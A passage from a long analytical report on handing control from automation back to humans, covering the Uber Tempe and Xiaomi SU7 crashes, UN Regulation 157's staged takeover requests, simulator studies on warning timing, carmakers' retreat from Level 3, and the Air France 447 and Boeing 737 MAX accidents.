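The Board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, but Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would not watch it.

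### Tongling: a fast response to a late warning

Much less is public about Tongling, and the timeline comes from Xiaomi. 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, a Chinese newspaper report, reproduced the company's log:

| Time on 29 March 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle warning; the car starts to slow |
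| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steering 22 degrees left with the brake pedal at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact with the concrete barrier |

The car was on an expressway at night, where roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other side. The last speed Xiaomi reported was 97 km/h, according to Carscoops.

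Press accounts of the final seconds differ. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives at most three seconds from the warning to the impact, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives three seconds from the takeover to the impact. The log records only whole seconds and supports the wider range in Global Times, which puts the impact two to four seconds after the warning.

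Both crashes fit on the handover timeline:

| Stretch of time | Tempe | Tongling |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to warning | 5.4 s | Not in the published log |
| Time budget | 0.2 s | 2 to 4 s |
| Warning to first deliberate input | 0.18 s | About 1 s |
| Takeover buffer | 0.02 s | 1 to 3 s |

(The Tempe operator had looked up before the alert, so 0.18 seconds is not her reaction time to it.)

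The Tongling driver took over in about a second, well below the simulator average of 2.72 seconds, but had a much shorter buffer than the 5 to 6 seconds that worked best in Delft. The published times are too coarse to determine whether harder braking would have prevented the crash. If the warning came two seconds before impact and the driver had braked one second later at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, close to the limit on a dry road, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 85 km/h. With three seconds of warning, it would have hit at roughly 20 km/h, and with four, it would have stopped in time.

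However, a Level 2 driver is not supposed to wait for a warning, and may have had earlier cues. In a China News Weekly article reposted by Wenxuecity (2025), a vehicle safety researcher said that LED signs announce expressway roadworks in advance, but that no smart car could read their text. The owner's manual also listed roadworks and barriers among the situations where the driver might have to take over. An attentive driver might therefore have slowed well before the car reacted. To settle this, investigators would need to establish how far away the signs and barrier were visible, as the Board did for the pedestrian in Tempe.

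The gap in the car's abilities was predictable. The Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) reports that the SU7's emergency braking did not respond to traffic cones or water-filled barriers. TechNode adds that it did not respond to guardrails either, and that this version of the car had no lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance well in the dark. The assistance system could therefore drive at expressway speed towards an obstacle that would not trigger the emergency braking.

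In September 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s in *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025). According to 界面新闻's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, some of the cars might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle rare extreme situations while the highway assistance was on. Xiaomi's remedy was a software update. The recall supports the view that the warning was part of the problem, but it covers a whole class of cars and does not establish what caused the Tongling crash.

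### Silent uncertainty uses up the person's time

A system that waits until it is nearly certain before warning anyone leaves the person less time to understand what is happening. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, which was evidence that it had not identified what was ahead. The operator got no sign of this, and the car kept its speed. Even an operator who was watching would have had reason to think the car was handling the situation.

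If a system warned people about every doubt, they would soon learn to ignore its false alarms. Braking for every doubt is also dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The Board does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but they make Uber's caution about braking easier to understand.

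Slowing gently is a less disruptive response to uncertainty than emergency braking. If Uber's car had braked at 2 m/s², far below its emergency limit, from the moment it left the curve, it would have reached the crash site about a second later and at about 37 km/h instead of 63. That second would have given the pedestrian more time to walk clear and the operator more time to look up. The car could have done this without classifying the pedestrian correctly.

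Uber instead improved the predictions and removed the hold on braking. The updated software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, where mistakes are easier to correct.

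### Can the car keep its driver attentive?

Uber's cars already had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, the company installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also put a second person back in the car. The Board said these changes began to address the problem, but it was judging their design rather than measuring their effect.

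A chime would have helped only a little in the final seconds. The operator's last look down began 6 seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded 3 seconds later, she would have had about one second to understand the scene and brake before the Board's deadline. The reports to a supervisor might have helped more, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds. A supervisor who had seen the same pattern on earlier shifts could have retrained her or taken her off the road.

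The SU7 had active attention warnings, but they did not prevent the crash. The last one came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning, long enough to drive almost 15 km. The driver may have been watching the road throughout, or may have been distracted in a way the car did not detect. One crash can't show how often such prompts work, because there is no accident to investigate when a prompt prevents one.

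The evidence so far supports using driver monitoring to reduce long periods of inattention, but not relying on it to prevent a crash when only seconds remain. A camera can detect a turned head much more easily than a driver's mistaken belief about what the car will do, and that belief was the problem on the Volvo track.

### The moral crumple zone

In both crashes the automation disengaged before impact, so a record of who was in control at impact would list the human. In Tempe, the human had been in control for 0.02 seconds, during which the car travelled about 35 centimetres.

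*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the way blame can fall on the nearest person when a complex system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who may have had little control over what happened. Elish posted the preprint in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash, and an Observer column, Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, later applied the idea to Uber's operator.

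The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The operator had a real chance to prevent it but chose to watch something else. The Board also faulted Uber. Uber had removed several other safeguards and made her the main one against failures it knew its software would have. The Tongling crash may fit better, depending on how early the driver could have seen the barrier.

Chinese courts have since moved towards sharing the liability. 刘 (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, a report in National Business Daily, describes crashes in which driver assistance switched off a second before impact. In a criminal case published as guidance in February 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that a person who turns on driver assistance is still the driver. Its September opinion on civil claims allows the manufacturer or seller to be held liable alongside the driver when a defect and the driver's fault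 together cause the harm. Judges may also order companies to hand over the car's complete records, so that victims don't have to rely on what the manufacturer chooses to publish.

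## Staged handover in cars that let the driver look away

The people at the wheel in Tempe and Tongling were supposed to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather, and its driver may look away but must be ready to take over. A driver absorbed in a film may have no idea what is happening outside, so engineers design the handover in steps: early notice where possible, then a request, a stronger warning and finally an automatic stop.

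The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out these steps for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods. The systems may be used only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

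### When the car must ask

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and its timing depends on the reason for the handover. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. The car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts to stop, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. It therefore has to issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, which is about 19 seconds before it would come to a stop.

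An unplanned event is one that the system can't foresee on a particular journey but is very likely to meet sooner or later, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event, or a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation's requirements.

In these cases, the regulation guarantees no minimum notice. A car that drives itself at 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 46 metres, or 2.8 seconds. Some cars have sensors with a longer range, but the minimum is far too short for a 10-second handover before an obstacle. The car can still stop by itself within that range, since braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, which leaves roughly half a second for the system to react.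 The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help.

### From the request to the automatic stop

The request to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is using one of the car's own screens for something else, the screen must stop showing it. Within 4 seconds, the request must become stronger and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still. The automation keeps driving throughout and may slow the car.

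If the driver still hasn't responded, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, the safe fallback in road vehicle rules. It switches on its hazard lights, makes the warning more urgent and comes to a stop. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so a car may drive itself above 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes during this manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. After the manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the driver can't turn it on again until they restart the car.

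The car must therefore normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop. In a planned handover, a driver who takes 12 seconds will find the car slowing down with its hazard lights on but still under control. This makes slow responses much less dangerous than in most simulator experiments, where the car hits an obstacle if the driver does nothing before the time budget runs out.

### Is the driver available?

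A graded handover works only if the driver can respond, so the car has to monitor the driver even when nothing is wrong. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds of the warning, the car must issue a takeover request.

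When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the automation switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The attention check is stricter than checking only for a hand on the wheel, but it can't detect the kind of misplaced trust that led to crashes on the Volvo test track.

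The table below shows two drivers travelling at 130 km/h. The first driver's response time is invented. The sleeping driver's timings assume that the car waits as long as the regulation allows before asking the driver to take over, then begins to stop as soon as the regulation allows.

| Time from request | Driver who responds | Driver who falls asleep |
|---|---|---|
| −45 s | Reads on the car's screen; the car detects signs of wakefulness | Gives the last sign of being awake |
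| −15 s | Still reading | Car treats the driver as unavailable and starts a warning |
| 0 s | Car requests a takeover before an exit; the screen stops showing the text | Car requests a takeover because the driver has not responded |
| 4 s | Looks up as the warning becomes stronger and the car adds a vibration | Sleeps through the stronger warning |
| 6 s | Holds the wheel and looks ahead; the automation switches off | Still asleep |
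| 10 s | Drives towards the exit | Car switches on its hazard lights and starts to brake |
| 19 s | Nears the exit | Car has stopped |

The car with the sleeping driver travels just over 2 km between the driver's last sign of being awake and the stop. This is acceptable if the automation is working, because the only problem is that the driver is asleep. If the car meets a problem it can't handle during that time, nobody is ready to help.

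### What if the sleeping driver wakes up?

A driver who wakes halfway through the sequence may be more dangerous than one who stays asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who napped in a simulator after a short night's sleep. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a reclined seat. The car then raised the backrest, sounded a warning and gave 30 seconds' notice that the automation would switch off.

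Drivers who had just woken from the deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep made more errors than drivers who were already awake before the request. The woken drivers' hearts were beating faster, but their brain activity still showed low alertness. Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep, while the increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. A near-normal takeover time is therefore weak evidence that a driver who has just woken up is fit to drive.

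Tomzig and colleagues recommend that systems avoid waking people from deep sleep, or give them enough time to recover before they take over. They note that aviation guidelines recommend 15 to 20 minutes between a pilot's nap and a return to duty. A car 500 metres from its exit cannot wait that long. The attention check in Regulation 157 does not solve this problem, because someone who has just woken up can look straight ahead and hold the wheel. If the car can stop safely, that may be better than a takeover by a driver who is barely awake.

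### Emergencies that the car must handle alone

In an emergency, Regulation 157 requires the car to act without relying on the driver. It treats a collision as imminent if the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid it. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, steer around the hazard or do both, and it continues to drive itself afterwards. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

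Some of the required reactions are faster than almost any takeover. Suppose another car cuts in at a speed 30 km/h lower. The regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

8.33 / (2 × 6) + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds,

where 8.33 m/s is the difference in speed. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.) That is less than half the average takeover time in simulator studies, so a request at this point would be useless.

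The regulation accepts that the car may be unable to avoid some other collisions, but forbids the system from switching itself off when it faces one. By contrast, Uber's test car relied on its operator during the last second, and in some Chinese crashes driver assistance switched off just before impact. The car must also record takeover requests, driver overrides and emergency manoeuvres, along with the reasons for them. The timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, so investigators of a crash like the one in Tongling would need the car's separate crash recorder for finer detail.

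### Do two warnings work better than one?

The regulation prescribes one request that becomes stronger. Some researchers have tested an earlier step, in which the car asks the driver to watch the road but keeps driving. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, call this a monitoring request. The request temporarily turns a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car.

A simulator study in Munich tested staged handover with 41 people. The car drove through towns and countryside while the participants did a task on a tablet. In one version, the car said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each zebra crossing, and 7 seconds later it issued a takeover request if pedestrians were crossing. If the crossing was clear, it cancelled the monitoring request and drove on. In the other version, participants got only the takeover request, 5 seconds before the car would have hit a pedestrian.

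After the monitoring request, people looked up at the road. They then responded faster to the takeover request and kept a longer minimum time to collision than people who received only one warning. They also reported lower workload and more trust in the system.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging, because the two-step version gave people 12 seconds' notice in total and the other gave them 5. A single takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have worked as well. But the car could not have predicted that early whether anyone would cross, so drivers would have had to take over at many empty crossings. A monitoring request is useful because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the driver's attention.

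Lu and colleagues then added a final drive in which pedestrians crossed but the car gave only the monitoring request. Drivers responded later than when both warnings came, and some did not respond at all. They had been told to watch the road, but had apparently learned to wait for the second warning. An early warning can therefore make a later silent failure harder to catch if drivers come to expect two warnings every time.

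### How far apart should the warnings be?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, varied the time between the two warnings. Their 32 participants, aged 19 to 26, played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. The car said "attention please", and then "take over please" 7 seconds before it would have hit an obstacle. Each person experienced four intervals:

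| Time between warnings | Hand on wheel, after first warning | Takeover time, after second warning | Self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.30 s | 1.52 s | 23.7 |
| 5 s | 3.64 s | 1.15 s | 26.5 |
| 7 s | 4.37 s | 1.25 s | 25.5 |
| 9 s | 5.39 s | 1.52 s | 25.9 |

The average driver had not yet reached the wheel when the second warning came after 3 seconds, but had been holding it for more than a second when the warning came after 5. With a 9-second interval, drivers had plenty of time to prepare but took over more slowly again, perhaps because their attention had drifted. The researchers judged 5 seconds the best interval overall, although drivers rated 5 and 7 seconds about equally useful.

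The interval had no significant effect on how violently people manoeuvred, and nobody crashed. This may be because the second warning always came 7 seconds ahead and the road was free of other traffic. After the average takeover time is subtracted, the takeover buffer was 5.5 to 5.9 seconds in every condition, within the range that worked best in Delft. The experiment is better evidence on how to prepare a driver than on how to prevent crashes. Most of its participants had little driving experience.

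Drivers may need much longer than 5 seconds to understand a complicated scene. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which situation awareness kept improving with up to 20 seconds of notice. Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024) found that a two-stage procedure improved lane changes after planned takeovers. Drivers' eyes moved around widely at first, and their gaze became steadier and more central only after about 20 to 30 seconds of preparation. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage version for this purpose, which gives the driver information, then a warning, then a command.

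### Showing the driver how sure the car is

A car can show its confidence continuously instead of giving separate warnings. Lu and colleagues describe several designs, including a strip of lights that changes colour with the level of risk and a bar that shows how well the automation is working. In one simulator experiment, a symbol appeared when the automation was uncertain how to respond, for example because the vehicle ahead was straddling two lanes. The car gave no takeover request, so drivers had to decide whether to act. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision than those who had not.

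Such a display could have shown the software's uncertainty in Tempe, but an operator looking at a phone probably would not have seen it. A continuous display is least useful to a driver absorbed in something else, and a driver who keeps checking it benefits less from being allowed to look away.

*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a version that presented none. The 225 online participants rated the versions with information more highly, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation. This is a reason to be cautious about the self-rated awareness scores in the Tetris experiment.

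### Can a car predict its own failures?

A car can give early notice only of problems that it can foresee. Problems tied to a fixed location are the easiest to foresee. The monitoring requests at zebra crossings needed only a map and the car's position, so the car could issue them before its sensors detected anything. A car can give early notice of roadworks in the same way if its map is up to date.

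Other problems build up gradually. Regulation 157 requires the car to check continuously for failures and for changes in how far its sensors can detect objects. If heavy rain shortens that distance, the car must adapt, for instance by slowing down or handing control back. It can do this before it has missed anything, so a graded handover suits thickening fog much better than a lorry suddenly dropping its load.

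The hardest case is a car that works normally but is about to misjudge a particular scene. Software could check for warning signs, such as unstable classifications or disagreement between sensors. But dangerous misjudgements are rare, so even an accurate predictor might produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, and a predictor catches 90 percent of these mistakes but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other stretches. Over 10,000 stretches, or about 28 hours of driving, the predictor will produce on average 0.9 correct warnings and 100 false ones. The driver gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and fewer than one warning in 100 is real. To make about half the warnings real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent.

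Predicting further ahead makes this harder because the evidence is weaker. When a prediction is weak, the car could just slow slightly or ask the driver to look up, and save takeover requests for stronger evidence. But a review that Lu and colleagues cite concluded that automated cars often can't tell in time that they will need help, and in those cases better-designed warnings make little difference.

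### The retreat of Mercedes and BMW

Mercedes-Benz was one of the first carmakers to put a Level 3 system into series production. German regulators approved its Drive Pilot in late 2021. After a takeover request, the driver had 10 seconds to respond before the car began to stop, the shortest wait that Regulation 157 normally permits.

Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot. According to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the new S-Class launched in January 2026 without it, and the updated EQS lost it too. The report describes a system that worked only up to 64 km/h, on congested motorways, in daylight and good weather, and in areas with detailed maps. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany or $2,500 a year in the United States. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, acknowledged its usefulness was limited and said being first with a technology does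 not mean meeting customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 assistance and, some time after 2030, skip to Level 4, where the car needs no driver as a fallback.

BMW is similarly not offering its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, but it is continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 and later shelved it. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes this to costs, technical challenges and uncertain demand, and adds that carmakers take on more legal risk and have to test more thoroughly when the car is responsible for driving.

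Mercedes and BMW gave commercial reasons for the change, and neither blamed the difficulty of handing control back to drivers. Mercedes' replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can handle city streets and junctions as well as motorways, so customers get help on many more roads. But the driver must again watch the road the whole time, rather than just being ready to take over when asked, and this brings back the problems of attention and misplaced trust.

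### GM and China continue

General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away on motorways, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that GM has since announced plans to extend it to petrol-powered pickups and SUVs. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, rejects the Level 3 label. He distinguishes systems that need a person ready to help from systems that do not, and says GM intends to build the second kind.

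Earlier reports on the project said that a person would still have to take over at motorway exits and in complex city traffic. These are mostly planned handovers, so the car can give plenty of notice. Whether GM has really moved beyond Level 3 depends less on the name than on what the car does when the driver fails to respond. The car doesn't need the driver's help if it can always reach a safe stop alone, but if it sometimes depends on the driver to avoid a crash, GM will face the same handover problem as any other Level 3 carmaker.

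On 4 August 2026, China's industry ministry published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that Level 3 systems will have to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The standard also specifies when and how a car must carry out its safe fallback, and requires the automation to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. Manufacturers must tell users what the system can't do and when the user's role changes. They must also support their safety case with simulations, track tests and road tests.

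China granted conditional permits to two Level 3 car models in 2025, and one researcher quoted by 蔺 expects large-scale use by 2027. Driver monitoring should help prevent handovers to people who are absent or asleep, but it can't ensure that an available driver will understand a sudden problem in time. The rules for the safe fallback therefore matter at least as much.

### Failures with no advance sign

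Staging a handover divides up the available time but doesn't add to it. If a computer or the power supply fails without warning, the car can't alert the driver early. Regulation 157 then allows the car to start a minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting 10 seconds. If a severe failure leaves the car unable to meet the normal requirements, the regulation requires only that the system try to enable a safe transfer to the driver. The driver may therefore have to take over with little notice when the brakes have failed or a tyre has burst, and the car is unusually hard to control.

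Backup hardware protects against these failures better than another warning would. GM's test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and 12-volt power, so the car should still be able to slow down and steer if one of these parts fails. This gives the car time to stop, and perhaps gives the driver time to take over.

Duplicate parts may not help if the software misinterprets the scene with high confidence, because the car then detects no failure and issues no takeover request, and the graded handover never begins. Under Regulation 157, a single perception error should not lead to a dangerous event, and it is up to manufacturers to demonstrate how they prevent this. A Level 3 driver who is reading, as the rules allow, will probably notice such an error only when the car brakes, swerves or hits something, whereas a Level 2 driver who is watching the road has at least some chance of noticing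 it sooner.

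## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: sudden workload and assumed reaction times

An airliner can't stop in flight, so its pilots have to take over when the automation fails. They are better prepared than drivers because they practise emergencies in simulators and work in pairs, and they often have minutes before they hit anything. Yet between 2009 and 2019, three crews lost control of their aircraft after sensor failures that the manufacturers had expected pilots to manage.

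Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The Airbus pilots had to take over when the automation switched off, whereas the Boeing pilots were already flying by hand when an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down.

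### Air France 447: 4 minutes and 23 seconds

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes Air France 447 cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off.

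The flight controls also switched from their normal mode to a backup mode called alternate law. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and lose lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. In normal mode, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law does not have that protection, and the aircraft responds differently when the pilot rolls it. In cruise, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning.

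| Time after autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | Left speed display recovers |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 s |
| 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; the warning stops seconds later |
| About 2 min 12 s | Pilot lowers the nose; the warning returns |
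| 4 min 23 s | Impact |

The pilot made his first input within seconds, about 40 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. That was a fast takeover by the measure researchers use for drivers. But he rolled the aircraft from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. It peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at about 10,000 feet a minute.

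The situation called for much gentler inputs. Alternate law would have kept the aircraft nearly level with no stick input, although the pilots would have had to add some thrust, which the automation had just reduced. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on setting suitable pitch and thrust. The speed readings also recovered on their own within about a minute, after 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

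Air France 447's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they did not display a message about it to the crew. The screen listed the consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control mode. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and then reappeared with an instruction to climb.

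The second co-pilot noticed the climb and told the pilot flying to descend, but then went back to diagnosing the failure. The BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept raising the nose. It suggested he may have feared flying too fast, wanted to climb out of the cloud, or been absorbed in controlling the roll.

### Why the stall warning stopped

Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees.

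The A330's angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work. To prevent false warnings, the computers reject their readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. An airliner should never be that slow in flight, but in a deep stall the air strikes the Pitot probes at a slant, and the measured speed can fall far below the real one. On Flight 447, the computers therefore rejected correct angle-of-attack readings and silenced the stall warning.

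On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose above 60 knots, the readings became valid and the warning returned. When he pulled back, it stopped again. The BEA found that on at least two occasions he responded to the returning warning by pulling back. Anyone who trusted this pattern would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

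The reversal can't explain how the stall began, because the pilot had been raising the nose for well over a minute before the reversal started. The BEA also thought it was probably too late to recover by then. The reversal matters more for the captain, who returned just as the warning stopped and had to work out what was happening from displays that appeared only intermittently.

### Startle and automation surprise

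Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud noise. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and it can last until they find an explanation. In automation surprise, a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot explain. The BEA uses "startle effect" loosely for both the pilots' first reaction and the confusion that followed.

The BEA regarded the initial surprise as normal for any crew. It also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Their flights ended safely, so omitting the manoeuvre was not enough to cause a crash. But their reactions suggest that the Air France pilots' disbelief of the stall warning was not unusual.

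The pilots' training had also not included surprise. They had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but in a known scenario and without the burst of messages they received over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls at low altitude, expecting the warning and with their response prepared.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well such training carries over to unexpected events in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. Eighteen airline pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures on take-off in a Boeing 747 simulator, both as presented in training and unexpectedly. They handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way, but their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied widely. The sample was small, and a real emergency could well surprise pilots more than a simulated one. The experiment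 still shows that passing a rehearsed test is weak evidence of how a pilot will react without warning.

The BEA points out that when pilots profoundly lose their understanding of a situation, they can become unable both to control the aircraft and to diagnose the fault. This undermines the common safety assumption that the two are separate defences, with pilots first controlling the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault. On Air France 447, poor control of the aircraft made the problem harder to understand, and trying to understand it drew the pilots' attention away from flying.

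### An automatic function that kept acting

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can also make this adjustment, called trim, with switches on their control wheels.

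The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original MCAS design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate it, even if the sensor on the other side gave a different reading. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To end the cycle, they had to turn off two cut-out switches between the seats, as in the procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

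Before Lion Air 610's last flight, mechanics fitted a left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the flight manual and crew training did not include MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not available on the aircraft.

### The three-second assumption

Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on the assumption that crews would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds. Indonesian investigators found this assumption wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with normal use of the controls and follow the memorised procedure if it continued. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed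 such assumptions.

Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond made an unwanted MCAS activation look less dangerous. Boeing classified this failure in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the classification determined how strictly Boeing had to guard against it. If the pilots were slower or more confused than assumed, the aircraft had too little protection against the failure.

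Boeing tested pilots' responses to only part of the failure in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts might affect the pilots' response.

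On Lion Air 610, a single faulty sensor produced several misleading warnings, some of which contradicted each other. Less than three minutes after takeoff, an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while a controller was reading a ground speed of 322 knots from the radar. Seconds later, the markings for minimum and maximum speed merged on the captain's display, leaving no speed that looked safe.

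### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the evening before, and the crew on that flight landed safely. The captain compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in a spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and used the cut-out switches.

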